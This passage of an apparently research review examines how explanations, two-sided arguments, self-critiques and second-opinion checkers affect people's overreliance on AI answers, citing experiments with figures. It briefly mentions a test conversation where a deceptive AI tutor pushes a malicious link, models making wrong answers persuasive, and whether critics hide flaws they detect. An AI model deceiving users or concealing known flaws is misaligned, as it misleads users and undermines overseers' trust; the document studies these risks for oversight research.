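The 61.0% differs slightly from overreliance in the usual sense, however. People who adopted a suggestion when the model was wrong were still right 22.0% of the time, so they can't all have adopted its wrong answer. Most likely, "adopting" meant taking either of the two displayed answers, and the second was sometimes correct. If so, about 48% of responses on these questions were wrong answers taken from the screen. Likewise, accuracy when the model was correct was only 60.9%, so at least 16% of responses adopted a wrong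 suggestion even then. Some people would also have given the same answers without seeing the suggestions.

Rejecting the model's suggestions helped only a little. When the model was wrong, people who rejected its suggestion were right 28.9% of the time. The questions were hard, and someone who doesn't know the answer gains little from distrusting the AI.

### Answering parts of the problem

In the same study, another group worked on parts of each question. GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine smaller ones and answered them all. People then had to answer those where the model's confidence was below 80%, about a fifth of them, and the model combined everything into a final answer.

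Accuracy did not rise when the model had originally been right, so the lopsided gain from seeing two answers disappeared. Xu and colleagues conclude that the risk of overreliance is lower when people answer parts of a problem without seeing the model's answers. But they contradict themselves about whether people saw those answers. In their analysis they write that people did not, but they describe an interface that displayed the model's proposed answers beside each part. The model also wrote the final answer, so people did not accept or reject an answer in the usual way.

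The method didn't help overall either. Across all 122 questions, accuracy was 26.3% with the method, 28.4% for people alone, and 38.3% for people shown two answers. The method did better on questions that required looking up several separate facts, where the majority answer was right 55% of the time, up from 45%.

GPT-5-mini got all 17 questions about deceptive assistants wrong. In one conversation, an AI tutor was trying to get a user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split the problem into ten questions about gardening, the topic of the conversation, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. People can answer every question correctly and still miss the error if the AI has left out the question that matters.

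### What if both answers are wrong?

A contrast chosen by the AI has the same weakness. In Miller's imagined dialogue, the user objects that an octopus also has eight legs, and the program replies that it only classifies arthropods, the group that includes insects and spiders. If the picture did show an octopus, the animal would have eight legs rather than six, and "spider" would be a better match than "beetle", but both labels would be wrong.

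Explaining why one answer is better than another covers every option if there are only two. With seven exercises to choose from, showing that one is better than another leaves five untested. A poor answer can also look good when compared with a weaker one.

The exercise experiment had this flaw by design. Whenever the AI was wrong, it suggested the mistake laypeople were most likely to make, and the predicted rival was their next most likely mistake. Buçinca and colleagues think this may be why seeing a second option did not reduce overreliance, even though it had in some earlier studies. On the questions the AI got wrong, people with any kind of AI help were right only 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without it.

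Participants who rejected the AI's suggestion chose the displayed rival answer significantly more often than people who had seen no rival. They chose a random rival about as often as a predicted one. A person who rejects a wrong suggestion can therefore end up choosing a wrong rival instead.

Two wrong suggestions don't always lead people to a wrong answer. Xu and colleagues looked at questions where neither displayed answer was correct. On 18 of them, most participants still found the right answer, often because a suggestion was nearly right and easy to correct. On another 15, most people working alone were right, but most of those who saw the suggestions were wrong.

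One reply to the objection is that the predicted human answer would often be correct. In the exercise experiment, the lay model matched the expert model on 60% of a new set of fictional people. If an AI's mistakes were unrelated to laypeople's, the predicted rival might be right more often than not when the AI was wrong. But real mistakes overlap more than that, since hard questions are hard for everyone. The explanation would also still give reasons against the right answer. Nobody in the experiment saw the predicted contrast in that situation, so it doesn't show whether people would have noticed.

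Another option is to let the person choose the alternative that the explanation compares with the system's answer. In Winikoff's system, the user names it in the question. This guarantees that the explanation covers the alternative the person cares about, but not that the alternative is right or that the explanation treats it fairly. In the exercise experiment, the group whose own answers served as the alternative accepted as many wrong suggestions as the other groups. Winikoff also found some evidence that contrastive answers raised trust and confidence that the system was correct, which would be a drawback when it is wrong.

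Buçinca and colleagues recommend showing contrastive explanations only when the AI is confident. That would remove some errors, but not confident ones. On the questions about deceptive assistants, GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

The more direct remedy is to compare the AI's answer with every plausible rival. If the user names no rival, Winikoff's system gives the reasons that apply to any of the valid ones. This makes the explanation longer, and it can still cover only the options available to the system. A multiple-choice question lists every option, and the model in the experiment by Cohen and colleagues was instructed to comment on each one, which may partly explain why the LSAT students did so well.

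## Does it help to show arguments for and against the answer?

A two-sided explanation leaves the reader to judge the answer, unlike a comparison with a rival answer. In experiments, people who see both sides accept fewer wrong answers, but they often accept fewer correct ones too. There is weaker evidence that they get better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

### How a model writes both sides

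Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, used ChatGPT to help people check factual claims. They gave it each claim with ten passages from Wikipedia, and used separate prompts to have it explain why the claim was true and why it was false. Readers saw the two explanations side by side. Palod and colleagues used a single prompt for their exam problems, asking the model DeepSeek V3 for up to 250 words on why an answer might be correct and up to 250 on why it might be incorrect.

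The model has to argue both for and against the answer, so one of the two arguments always defends a false conclusion. Sometimes it is easy to see which one. One true claim in the fact-checking experiment was that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet had more than 13 moons. ChatGPT's argument against it cited proposed missions as proof of a second visit, and treated 14 moons as contradicting "more than 13".

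It can also be hard to tell which argument is weaker. In one exam problem, the AI had worked out an integral correctly, and the argument against its answer listed mistakes that would have made the calculation wrong, such as forgetting to halve a result. The AI had made none of them, but someone who can't do the calculus has no way of knowing that.

### Why it might work

A one-sided explanation makes the AI seem sure of its answer because it includes nothing against it. Adding an argument against the answer weakens that impression and may give readers a reason for doubt that they would not have thought of. Ajwani and colleagues found that a misleading explanation's only fault may be what it leaves out. An argument for the opposite answer may well include the missing fact.

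Showing both arguments would raise only $c$ if it just removed the impression that the AI is sure, but would also raise $d'$ if it gave readers a usable reason for doubt. $d'$ can rise only if readers can see that the argument for the true conclusion is better than the argument for the false one.

### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes dropping the recommendation as well. He asks readers to imagine two friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always says what the right decision is, even when unsure, and then defends it. Prudence rarely gives an opinion, but asks what you are proposing and offers evidence for and against it and any alternatives you raise. When Miller put the choice to an audience of more than 100 people, only three preferred Bluster.

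Miller calls a system that behaves like Prudence "evaluative AI". In his example, a doctor must decide which of seven conditions caused a mark on a patient's skin. The system highlights the three most likely conditions without choosing between them. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, the screen lists the mark's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for it. It lists the irregular shape, the itching and a recent change of colour as evidence against it. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind for skin images.

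The main argument for the proposal is that people given a single recommendation fixate on it, looking for support for that option and neglecting the others. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did little better. The trainees who made the best decisions settled on an idea early and then looked for evidence against it.

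*Show me the evidence* (2026) groups evaluative AI with cognitive forcing, since both encourage people to consider the evidence for themselves. Miller thinks cognitive forcing doesn't go far enough. In his view, a system that delays its recommendation is still Bluster, because it still gives its opinion after the delay.

He also concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing several options takes more effort than reading one recommendation. He therefore recommends the approach for important, infrequent decisions that leave time to think. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, also warns that decision-makers may prefer a simple recommendation because it is easier.

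### Testing Miller's proposal on house prices

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the proposal with 302 people, who judged whether each of 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. The AI was a simple statistical model, not a language model, and the researchers chose houses so that it was wrong about half of them. Its evidence took the form of a number for each feature of a house, such as its age:

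$$\text{woe}(h \mid x) = \log \frac{P(x \mid h)}{P(x \mid \text{not } h)}.$$

This is the "weight of evidence" that feature $x$ gives to price band $h$. If a certain age is three times as common among low-priced houses as among the rest, its weight for "low" is log 3, or about +1.1. If it is a third as common, the weight is −1.1, and if it is equally common, the weight is zero.

One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence on the predicted price band. Another saw the same evidence without the prediction. The third saw the evidence on all three bands, also without the prediction. For the two groups that saw no prediction, Le and colleagues counted how often people's choices matched the one the AI had made. The values of $d'$ and $c$ come from applying the usual formulas to each group as a whole.

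| Display | Matched correct predictions | Matched wrong predictions | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 82.2% | 73.9% | 0.28 | −0.78 |
| Its evidence only | 58.8% | 54.2% | 0.12 | −0.16 |
| Evidence on all three bands | 75.6% | 53.3% | 0.61 | −0.39 |

Compared with showing the recommendation, showing evidence on all three bands significantly lowered overreliance, by about 21 percentage points, and significantly raised underreliance, by about seven. People did more than become warier, because their ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice roughly doubled. That increase was about three standard errors if every decision is treated as independent.

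Hiding the prediction alone lowered overreliance just as much, but people then missed many of the correct predictions. When they also saw evidence on the other bands, they recovered most of these without overrelying more. The comparison is a little unfair, because people who saw evidence on only one band weren't told which band it was for, and many stopped using the evidence and relied on what they knew about houses.

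People can also work out a hidden prediction from the evidence, because the model in effect picks the price band with the highest total weight of evidence. People who saw all the evidence chose the same band as the model in 53% of the cases where it was wrong, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among three bands. In a follow-up where participants explained their choices in writing, one house had sold for a high price, but the evidence all pointed to a medium price and strongly against a high one. Everyone who saw the full display chose medium.

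Participants also spread 100 points of likelihood over the three bands, which let the researchers score their confidence with the Brier score. For a person who gives answer $i$ a probability $C_i$, it is

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(C_i - A_i)^2,$$

where $A_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. Someone who gives an answer 90% scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, and someone who gives it 50% scores 0.25 either way. The average was 0.27 with evidence on all three bands and 0.29 with the recommendation (p = .016), a small but significant improvement. The groups took about equally long, despite the worry that weighing several options would be more work.

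The participants were ordinary people recruited online, while Miller had experts in mind. The AI was also wrong far more often than most people would tolerate, which gives an advantage to any display that makes people doubt the AI.

### Fact-checking with ChatGPT in 2023

Si and colleagues ran an early test of two-sided explanations from a language model, GPT-3.5. Each of 80 people judged 20 claims, half of them true, that other people had written to be hard to check. The model's one-sided explanations gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims. The two-sided display included no overall verdict, so the table again shows how often people's answers matched the verdict in the one-sided explanation. Each row covers 16 people.

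| Shown with the claim | Matched correct verdicts | Matched wrong verdicts | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 51% | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 65% | 0.74 | −0.76 |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 44% | 0.76 | −0.23 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 46% | 0.91 | −0.35 |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 57% | 0.95 | −0.65 |

Seeing both sides cut agreement with wrong verdicts by 21 percentage points (p = .009) and agreement with correct ones by 14 (p = .008). Nearly all of the effect was that people became less willing to accept verdicts in general (acceptance bias), as would be expected if they had only lost the impression that the AI was sure. Their ability to tell correct verdicts from wrong ones (discrimination) hardly changed. Because correct verdicts were much more common than wrong ones, these rates imply that overall accuracy was about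 69% with both sides, compared with the 74% Si and colleagues report for one-sided explanations. At these rates, two-sided explanations would make people more accurate than one-sided ones only if the AI were wrong more than 40% of the time.

Showing arguments for and against a claim also worked no better than showing the Wikipedia passages ChatGPT had used to write them. The judgments of people who read the passages matched ChatGPT's wrong verdicts about as often and its correct verdicts somewhat more often, but Si and colleagues found no significant advantage for either the passages or the two-sided arguments. People took two and a half minutes per claim with the passages, compared with one minute with a one-sided explanation.

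The claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for wins as a manager shows what the passages could add. He ranks fifth. ChatGPT argued for the claim by repeating that he ranked third and against it by saying he ranked fifth, and it cited Wikipedia both times. A reader who saw only the two arguments had to guess which number was right.

Si and colleagues analysed how people decided between the two sides, and found that they most often chose the stronger argument (41.8% of cases). In another 26.9%, both sides supported the same answer because ChatGPT failed to argue for the side it was given. For example, when given a claim about a single surviving sled from *Citizen Kane* to support, it wrote that there was more than one. People inferred that there was no good argument for that side, and they were often right. But this cue depends on the model being bad at defending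 falsehoods, so it would appear less often with a better model.

### Exam problems and reasoning traces

The main recent test is the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues. Twenty-five people saw each display, and each person judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong. Unlike Si and colleagues, they kept the AI's answer on the screen above the arguments for and against it.

Two other groups saw reasoning traces, the text that a reasoning model writes before its answer. One group read the full traces from DeepSeek R1, the reasoning model that produced the answers. The other read summaries of those traces written by GPT-4o-mini. Such summaries are closer to what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their users. A trace looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, but it may not reflect how the model computed it.

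The acceptance rates below come from the paper. (They differ by a point or so from the figures used earlier for false trust, because the paper gives two slightly different sets.)

| Shown | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.19 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |
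| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people were better at telling correct answers from wrong ones with every kind of explanation than with the answer alone, and slightly better with full traces than with two-sided explanations. These results do not support their conclusion that only the two-sided explanation improved this ability.

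Palod and colleagues support the claim by saying that only the two-sided format made people both accept more correct answers and reject more wrong ones than they did with the answer alone, but summaries of the trace did both too. They also say that traces raise acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. Traces raised acceptance of correct answers by about 15 points, but acceptance of wrong answers was 54.0% with a full trace and 54.2% without one.

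People accepted wrong answers least often with the two-sided format. Their bias towards acceptance also stayed at the level of the answer-only group, while one-sided explanations and full traces increased it. People judged 60.4% of answers correctly with either the two-sided format or the full trace, but the two tied only because the AI was right half the time. If it had been right 90% of the time, and people had accepted right and wrong answers as often as they did here, they would have judged about 72% of its answers correctly with the trace and 66% with the two-sided format.

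All of these differences could be noise, and the paper reports no significance tests. The percentages imply that the two-sided group accepted wrong answers in 45 of 96 judgments, and the answer-only group in 52 of 96. That gap of seven percentage points is about one standard error, even if each person's judgments were independent. The rise in $d'$ from 0.16 to 0.54 is about one and a half standard errors. The two-sided explanation was also allowed to be twice as long as the one-sided one, so some of its advantage might come from its length.

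### Can a case against the answer mislead people who know better?

Before seeing the AI's answer to each problem, participants in the exam experiment said whether they could solve it themselves. How accurately they judged the AI's answer depended on what they saw.

| Participant's own view | Answer only | One-sided | Two-sided | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer immediately | 80.0% | 76.9% | 61.5% | 63.6% |
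| Could perhaps solve it with time | 47.4% | 61.0% | 64.0% | 61.7% |
| Cannot solve it | 46.7% | 51.2% | 56.7% | 58.9% |

Two-sided explanations were associated with better judgment among people who were unsure of the answer and worse judgment among people who thought they knew it. In the confident group, 28.6% of the answers people accepted after seeing both sides were wrong, about the same as when they saw the answer alone (29.2%), so the extra mistakes were probably rejections of correct answers. Reading a fluent list of possible errors could well lead someone to abandon a correct judgment.

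This result is a reason for caution, but it is too uncertain to rely on. The 61.5% figure could come from as few as 13 judgments, and people may have misjudged what they knew. If the result holds up, it would matter most for experts, for whom Miller designed evaluative AI.

Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They rated one-sided explanations helpful most often (83.0%), followed by two-sided ones (72.4%), summaries (64.0%) and full traces (56.5%). When they called a full trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and judged it correctly 55.8% of the time. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6% of answers and judged 66.7% correctly. A confusing trace may therefore have made people more wary of the answer. But people gave these ratings after judging the answer, so some may have called the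 trace unhelpful because they had just rejected the answer.

With two-sided explanations, by contrast, people were right more often when they found the explanation helpful (64.0% of the time) than when they did not (50.9%).

### Reading both arguments before a conversation

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested two-sided arguments on people who could also question the AI. Psychologists had found decades earlier that explicitly considering the opposite makes people less biased towards what they already believe. Recchia and colleagues wanted to know whether doing so would also help people who expect an AI to be right.

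In the first of their two studies, 192 people answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They first stated how likely they thought each answer was. Half of them then read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. Everyone then talked freely with the model and gave new probabilities. The model had given the correct answer to exactly three of each person's four questions when the researchers asked it directly, and participants knew only that it was right most of the time. (The methods name GPT-3.5 as the model, though another passage names GPT-4.)

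The arguments did not detectably improve accuracy overall. People who read them were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for people who did not, and the model alone would have been right 75% of the time. The researchers had predicted that the arguments would increase accuracy, but their test of this was not significant (p = .43).

People who read both arguments were more accurate on the questions that the model had got wrong (p < .001), and Recchia and colleagues found no matching loss of accuracy on the questions it had got right. But they had not planned this analysis, and it covers one question per person. Across both groups, people reached the right answer on only 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model had supported the correct answer during the conversation, so the person did not have to catch a mistake.

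People who read both arguments also moved less towards the model's original answer. The average shift in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) was 1.07 with the arguments and 1.60 without them. Someone who began at 50% would therefore end at 74% instead of 83%. A planned test found no sign that the arguments helped people distinguish the model's right answers from its wrong ones (p = .48), which would have widened the gap between shifts towards right answers and shifts towards wrong ones.

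Brier scores were worse with the arguments (0.376) than without them (0.329, p = .006). These figures are not comparable with those for the house prices because researchers scale the score in different ways. Recchia and colleagues explain that both groups were about equally accurate, but people who had not read the arguments trusted the model more, and it was usually right. If a model is right 75% of the time, someone who always gives its answer a 75% chance of being right scores 0.19 on average, on the scale of the formula above. Someone who always gives it 55% scores 0.23, although both choose the same answers. In the house-price experiment, the AI was wrong half the time, so people lost less by doubting it.

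### Better judgment or less acceptance?

In all three language-model experiments, people made fewer mistakes on the questions the AI got wrong if they had seen arguments for and against its answer, although the evidence is firm only in the experiment by Si and colleagues. None of the experiments found a reliable gain in overall accuracy over a one-sided explanation or, in Recchia's experiment, over conversation alone.

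The studies differ on the drawbacks of showing both sides. Acceptance of correct answers fell by 14 points in the fact-checking experiment and by six in the exam experiment, though the six-point drop could be chance. Recchia and colleagues saw no loss of accuracy. One possible reason is that participants had different amounts of information. The fact-checkers had two opposing texts and no verdict, whereas Recchia's participants could ask the model which answer it favoured and why.

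For language models, then, the established effect of showing both sides is mostly that people become less ready to accept answers. Discrimination rose from 0.74 to 0.76 in the fact-checking experiment and from 0.44 to 0.54 in the exam experiment, but neither rise is distinguishable from zero. The house-price experiment found a clearer improvement, perhaps because its display showed how strong each piece of evidence was, so people could see at a glance when almost all of it counted against a price band.

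A language model that has to write up to 250 words for each side will usually produce a case for both, even when the facts strongly favor one. The reader then has to judge the strength of each case from the writing. Readers could often do this with GPT-3.5 because its case for the false side contradicted itself. Ajwani and colleagues found that GPT-4 was much better than two other models at making wrong answers convincing, so weak cases may become harder to spot as models improve. Letting each side answer the other, as in a debate, might expose weaknesses that a reader would miss.

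## Can an AI's criticism of its own answer help people catch its errors?

A self-critique is a model's written account of the flaws in its own answer. It resembles the case against the answer in a two-sided explanation, but it doesn't have to support a rival answer. It can just point out that a summary leaves something out or that a sum is wrong. It can also be empty if the model finds no flaws, whereas a two-sided explanation always includes a case against the answer.

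People find more flaws in an AI's answer when the AI criticizes it. It is much less certain that these critiques help people reject wrong answers without also rejecting right ones, partly because the main early experiments counted the flaws people found and didn't ask them to accept or reject an answer.

### Critiques of summaries

The method goes back to *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), by Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI. They trained one language model to summarise a particular aspect of a text, estimate whether a summary had flaws, write critiques, and estimate whether a critique was helpful. In one example, the task was to describe the setting of a story about a king named Steve. The answer placed the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that it was set in the video game Minecraft.

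In the main experiment, people listed every flaw they could find in summaries of long passages. For half of the summaries, they also saw up to eight critiques by the model, starting with those it rated most helpful, and could copy any of them into their list. They found about 50% more flaws with this help. When the same model had written the summary, people found at least one flaw in 78% of cases with the critiques and 54% without them. Their average rating of these summaries was 4.9 out of 7 with the critiques, down from 5.6 without them.

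A longer list of flaws may include some that aren't real, so the researchers also had people write misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to spot. Readers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. Each figure has a standard error of about five points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

The writers of the misleading summaries then judged whether the readers' other objections were valid. The share of valid objections was about the same with critiques (71%) as without (73%). But readers made more objections when they had critiques. The averages imply that invalid objections rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary, while valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96.

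The result for planted flaws is the best supported in the paper, but it isn't really about self-critique, because the model was critiquing summaries that people had written. Nobody had an independent record of the flaws in the model's own summaries, so the lower ratings could reflect better judgment or unfair criticism. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor one.

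### Does a model state every flaw it can detect?

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether the model's critiques mentioned every flaw the model could detect. The model wrote two summaries for the same question, and the researchers chose between them in two ways. In the first, they picked the summary that the model scored as less likely to have flaws. In the second, the model criticised both summaries, and they picked the one whose critique people judged less serious.

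Selecting summaries by the model's score gave better summaries than selecting them by its critiques, and the gap was about the same for small and large models. The score therefore seemed to reflect information about a summary's quality that a person reading the critiques would not get.

Saunders and colleagues suggest that the model might recognise the style of a writer whose summaries are often poor without having identified any particular mistake, so the gap doesn't mean that the model was hiding flaws. The gap also appeared in a logic puzzle, but the critiques did better than the score on six-digit addition and reading-comprehension questions.

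### Critics for code

OpenAI later trained a model to critique computer code, as described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, recorded what they had changed, and rated several critiques of the altered code. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to write critiques that people would rate highly. ChatGPT and CriticGPT started from the same underlying model, so this was close to self-critique.

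In one example, ChatGPT had to write a function that would open only files inside a folder called "safedir". Its code checked whether the file's location began with that name. CriticGPT objected that someone could get round the check by giving another folder a similar name.

CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors working alone. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent around 50 minutes on each review. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But the model also reported bugs that didn't exist and raised trivial complaints more often than people did.

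In OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, contractors edited critiques written by CriticGPT. The resulting reviews were about as thorough as the model's own and contained fewer invented bugs, though still more than reviews by people working alone. A second trainer preferred these joint reviews to unassisted ones more than 60% of the time.

A critic that raises more objections will usually find more real bugs and invent more false ones. McAleese and colleagues controlled this by generating 28 critiques of each answer and choosing the one with the highest value of

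$$\text{estimated quality} + \lambda \times \text{number of passages criticised}.$$

A higher $\lambda$ favours longer critiques, which point out more of the real errors but contain more false objections. The researchers did not know which value of $\lambda$ would help people most.

CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When it reported a problem, another contractor read the critique and re-rated the answer. In 24% of these cases, the second contractor agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading a critique, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem.

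### What should a user do with an objection?

Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and its critic objects to 70% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the critic would object to 140 of the 200 wrong ones and 160 of the 800 right ones.

| | Critic objects | Critic does not object | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Right answers | 160 | 640 | 800 |
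| Share wrong | 47% | 9% | 20% |

Although the critic is much more likely to object to a wrong answer than to a right one, more than half of its objections are false alarms, because there are four times as many right answers to object to. In general, if the AI is right with probability $p$, and the critic objects to a share $r_W$ of wrong answers and $r_R$ of right ones,

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{objection}) = \frac{(1-p)\,r_W}{(1-p)\,r_W + p\,r_R}.$$

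An objection is therefore a reason to check an answer, but not enough reason to reject it. On two-choice questions, a user who rejected every answer that drew an objection would be right 780 times out of 1,000, slightly less often than one who accepted everything. That user's overreliance would be only 30%, but they would have rejected 160 right answers along with 140 wrong ones. If checking always led the user to the right answer in those 300 cases, they would be right 940 times. Imperfect checking would still be better than accepting everything if it led to the right answer in more than 53% of those cases.

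If the AI raises no objection to its answer, the user can reasonably accept it when a mistake would do little harm. But 9% of these answers are still wrong, so the user should check them too when a mistake would do serious harm. If time is short, the user should check the answers with objections first. Checking those 300 would find 140 errors, compared with about 60 in 300 answers chosen at random.

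If the AI were more accurate, a larger share of the same critic's objections would be false alarms. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, only 16% of the answers the critic objected to would be wrong. Users who saw mostly false alarms might well stop reading the critiques.

If the critic always raises an objection, the presence of one doesn't help the user tell wrong answers from right ones. Objections would appear with all 1,000 answers, and 20% of those answers would still be wrong. The user would have to judge the content of every objection, which may be as hard as judging the answer. Saunders and colleagues made their model write a critique even when a summary was perfect. They suggested using the model's estimate of whether a summary had flaws to decide when to ask for a critique, and its estimate of helpfulness to screen the critiques.

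These calculations assume that people treat an objection as a warning and then check the answer. They may instead accept the critic's view as readily as they would have accepted the answer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises this risk for people who use critiques to evaluate AI systems, since they might always defer to a persuasive explanation.

### Advice from the model on how to check its answer

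A model can also suggest what a person should look up, without claiming to have found a flaw. In their second study, Recchia and colleagues tested this with 106 freelancers in Britain, recruited to answer 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered much the same subjects as those in the first study, which was on two-sided arguments.

For each question, participants first gave a probability for each answer. They then saw an answer from GPT-4 with its reasoning, and gave new probabilities. As before, they knew only that the model was usually right. It was actually right on 75% of the questions. After that, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI, and gave their final probabilities.

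Half of the participants also saw six questions that GPT-4 had written, which they could research to check its answer. One Lojban problem was to translate "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", and the two options differed only in whether they used *klaku* or *krixa*. GPT-4 gave high priority to finding the exact meaning of each word, and low priority to checking whether Lojban had a better way to express the sentence.

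The advice did not help. Participants who received it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who did not (p = .19). In the first wave of 67 people, those with the advice did significantly worse (p = .027). The difference disappeared in a second wave of 39 people, who had slightly different instructions and earned a bonus for correct answers.

Both groups became more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when that answer was wrong. The advice did not change how far people moved towards wrong answers, but people who received it moved less towards right ones (p = .028). That is the opposite of what a good intervention would do, though the researchers had not planned this analysis.

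Participants' notes suggest how research could make them more confident in a wrong answer. One person had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be right. But finding no contradiction is good evidence only if the search would probably have found one had the answer been wrong. Suppose 20 minutes of research would expose one wrong answer in ten and never cast doubt on a right one. If a model is right 75% of the time, finding nothing against its answer should then raise a person's confidence in that answer only from 75% to 77%.

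The advice was also often poor. Experts examined the questions that GPT-4 had suggested asking about the 12 problems it got wrong. Every problem had at least one suggested question that was likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer, but only 39% of all the suggested questions were likely to do so. Even among those GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%.

Recchia and colleagues also recruited ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answer. Their average accuracy was 73%, about the same as the other groups'. Two of them scored higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment, but two others scored only 50% and 58%. With only ten people, these results show little except that people vary widely in how well they research.

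### Can a model find its own mistake?

The main objection to self-critique is that a model may miss its own mistake. If it lacks a fact when it answers a question, it will usually still lack it when it criticises the answer, and if it misread the question, it may misread it again. GPT-5-mini made a similar mistake in the study by Xu and colleagues, when it broke up a question about a deceptive tutor into questions about gardening. The model may also defend its mistake, since people often reward answers that sound confident.

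On the other hand, Fok and Weld pointed out that when a problem takes a long search, checking an answer can be easier than producing it. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but that these models also produced helpful critiques of their own poor summaries more often than smaller models did. The researchers saw no strong reason to think this trend was a general law, and it was less clear on their artificial tasks.

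In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested how people used self-critiques on harder questions. They reasoned that a critique may be easier to judge than the answer itself because it already picks out the important steps. In their version, each critique compares two answers by the same model and gives its own conclusion, so it also argues for an answer.

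The 32 participants were graduates, but the mathematics and English exam questions were too hard for most of them. They answered some questions alone. For others, they saw two answers from a Qwen2.5 model, either on their own, with two critiques, or with those critiques and two critiques of the critiques.

| Questions and model | Alone | Two answers | Answers and critiques | Critiques of critiques added |
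|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, larger model | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, smaller model | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |

Most of the improvement came from seeing the model's answers. The critiques added 2 to 8 percentage points, and the next round of critiques reversed some of that gain. Based on the percentages, each figure seems to come from 64 judgments. If so, the critiques produced one to five extra correct answers, a difference that could easily be chance. People became more confident after seeing critiques, most clearly for mathematics with the smaller model, where confidence rose from 2.6 to 3.2 on a five-point scale.

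Wen and colleagues consider these results promising. In their experiments where people wrote all the answers and critiques, accuracy on an easier set of mathematics questions rose from 66% for answers to 83% for critiques and 91% for critiques of critiques. But much of that gain came from the extra effort. A majority vote among five independent answers, which took about as much total effort as one critique of critiques, was right 82% of the time.

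### Second opinions from a different model

A different model may catch mistakes that the first one misses. It can criticise the first answer, or answer the question itself and explain its answer if the answers differ. This helps less when the two models tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time on two-choice questions. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree 32% of the time, and only 6% of the answers they agree on will be wrong. If the second model repeats half of the first one's mistakes, they will disagree 20% of the time, and about 13% of the answers they agree on will be wrong. If they make all the same mistakes, they will never disagree, so comparing their answers will not reveal any errors.

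In the first two cases, the original answer is wrong half the time when the models disagree. Disagreement is therefore a reason to check the answer, but the user still does not know which model to believe. Agreement can also do harm by seeming to confirm a shared mistake, as the partial assessments did for the car buyers in the study by Mishra and colleagues.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested a separate AI checker at Google DeepMind. People judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The main comparison covered the 280 sentences on which the checker was least confident, where it was right only about 60% of the time.

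Seeing the checker's quotations, reasoning and verdict raised people's accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right, compared with 71.3% without help. But people relied on the checker too much, so they did significantly worse than without help when its verdict was wrong (p < .001), and their overall accuracy did not improve detectably.

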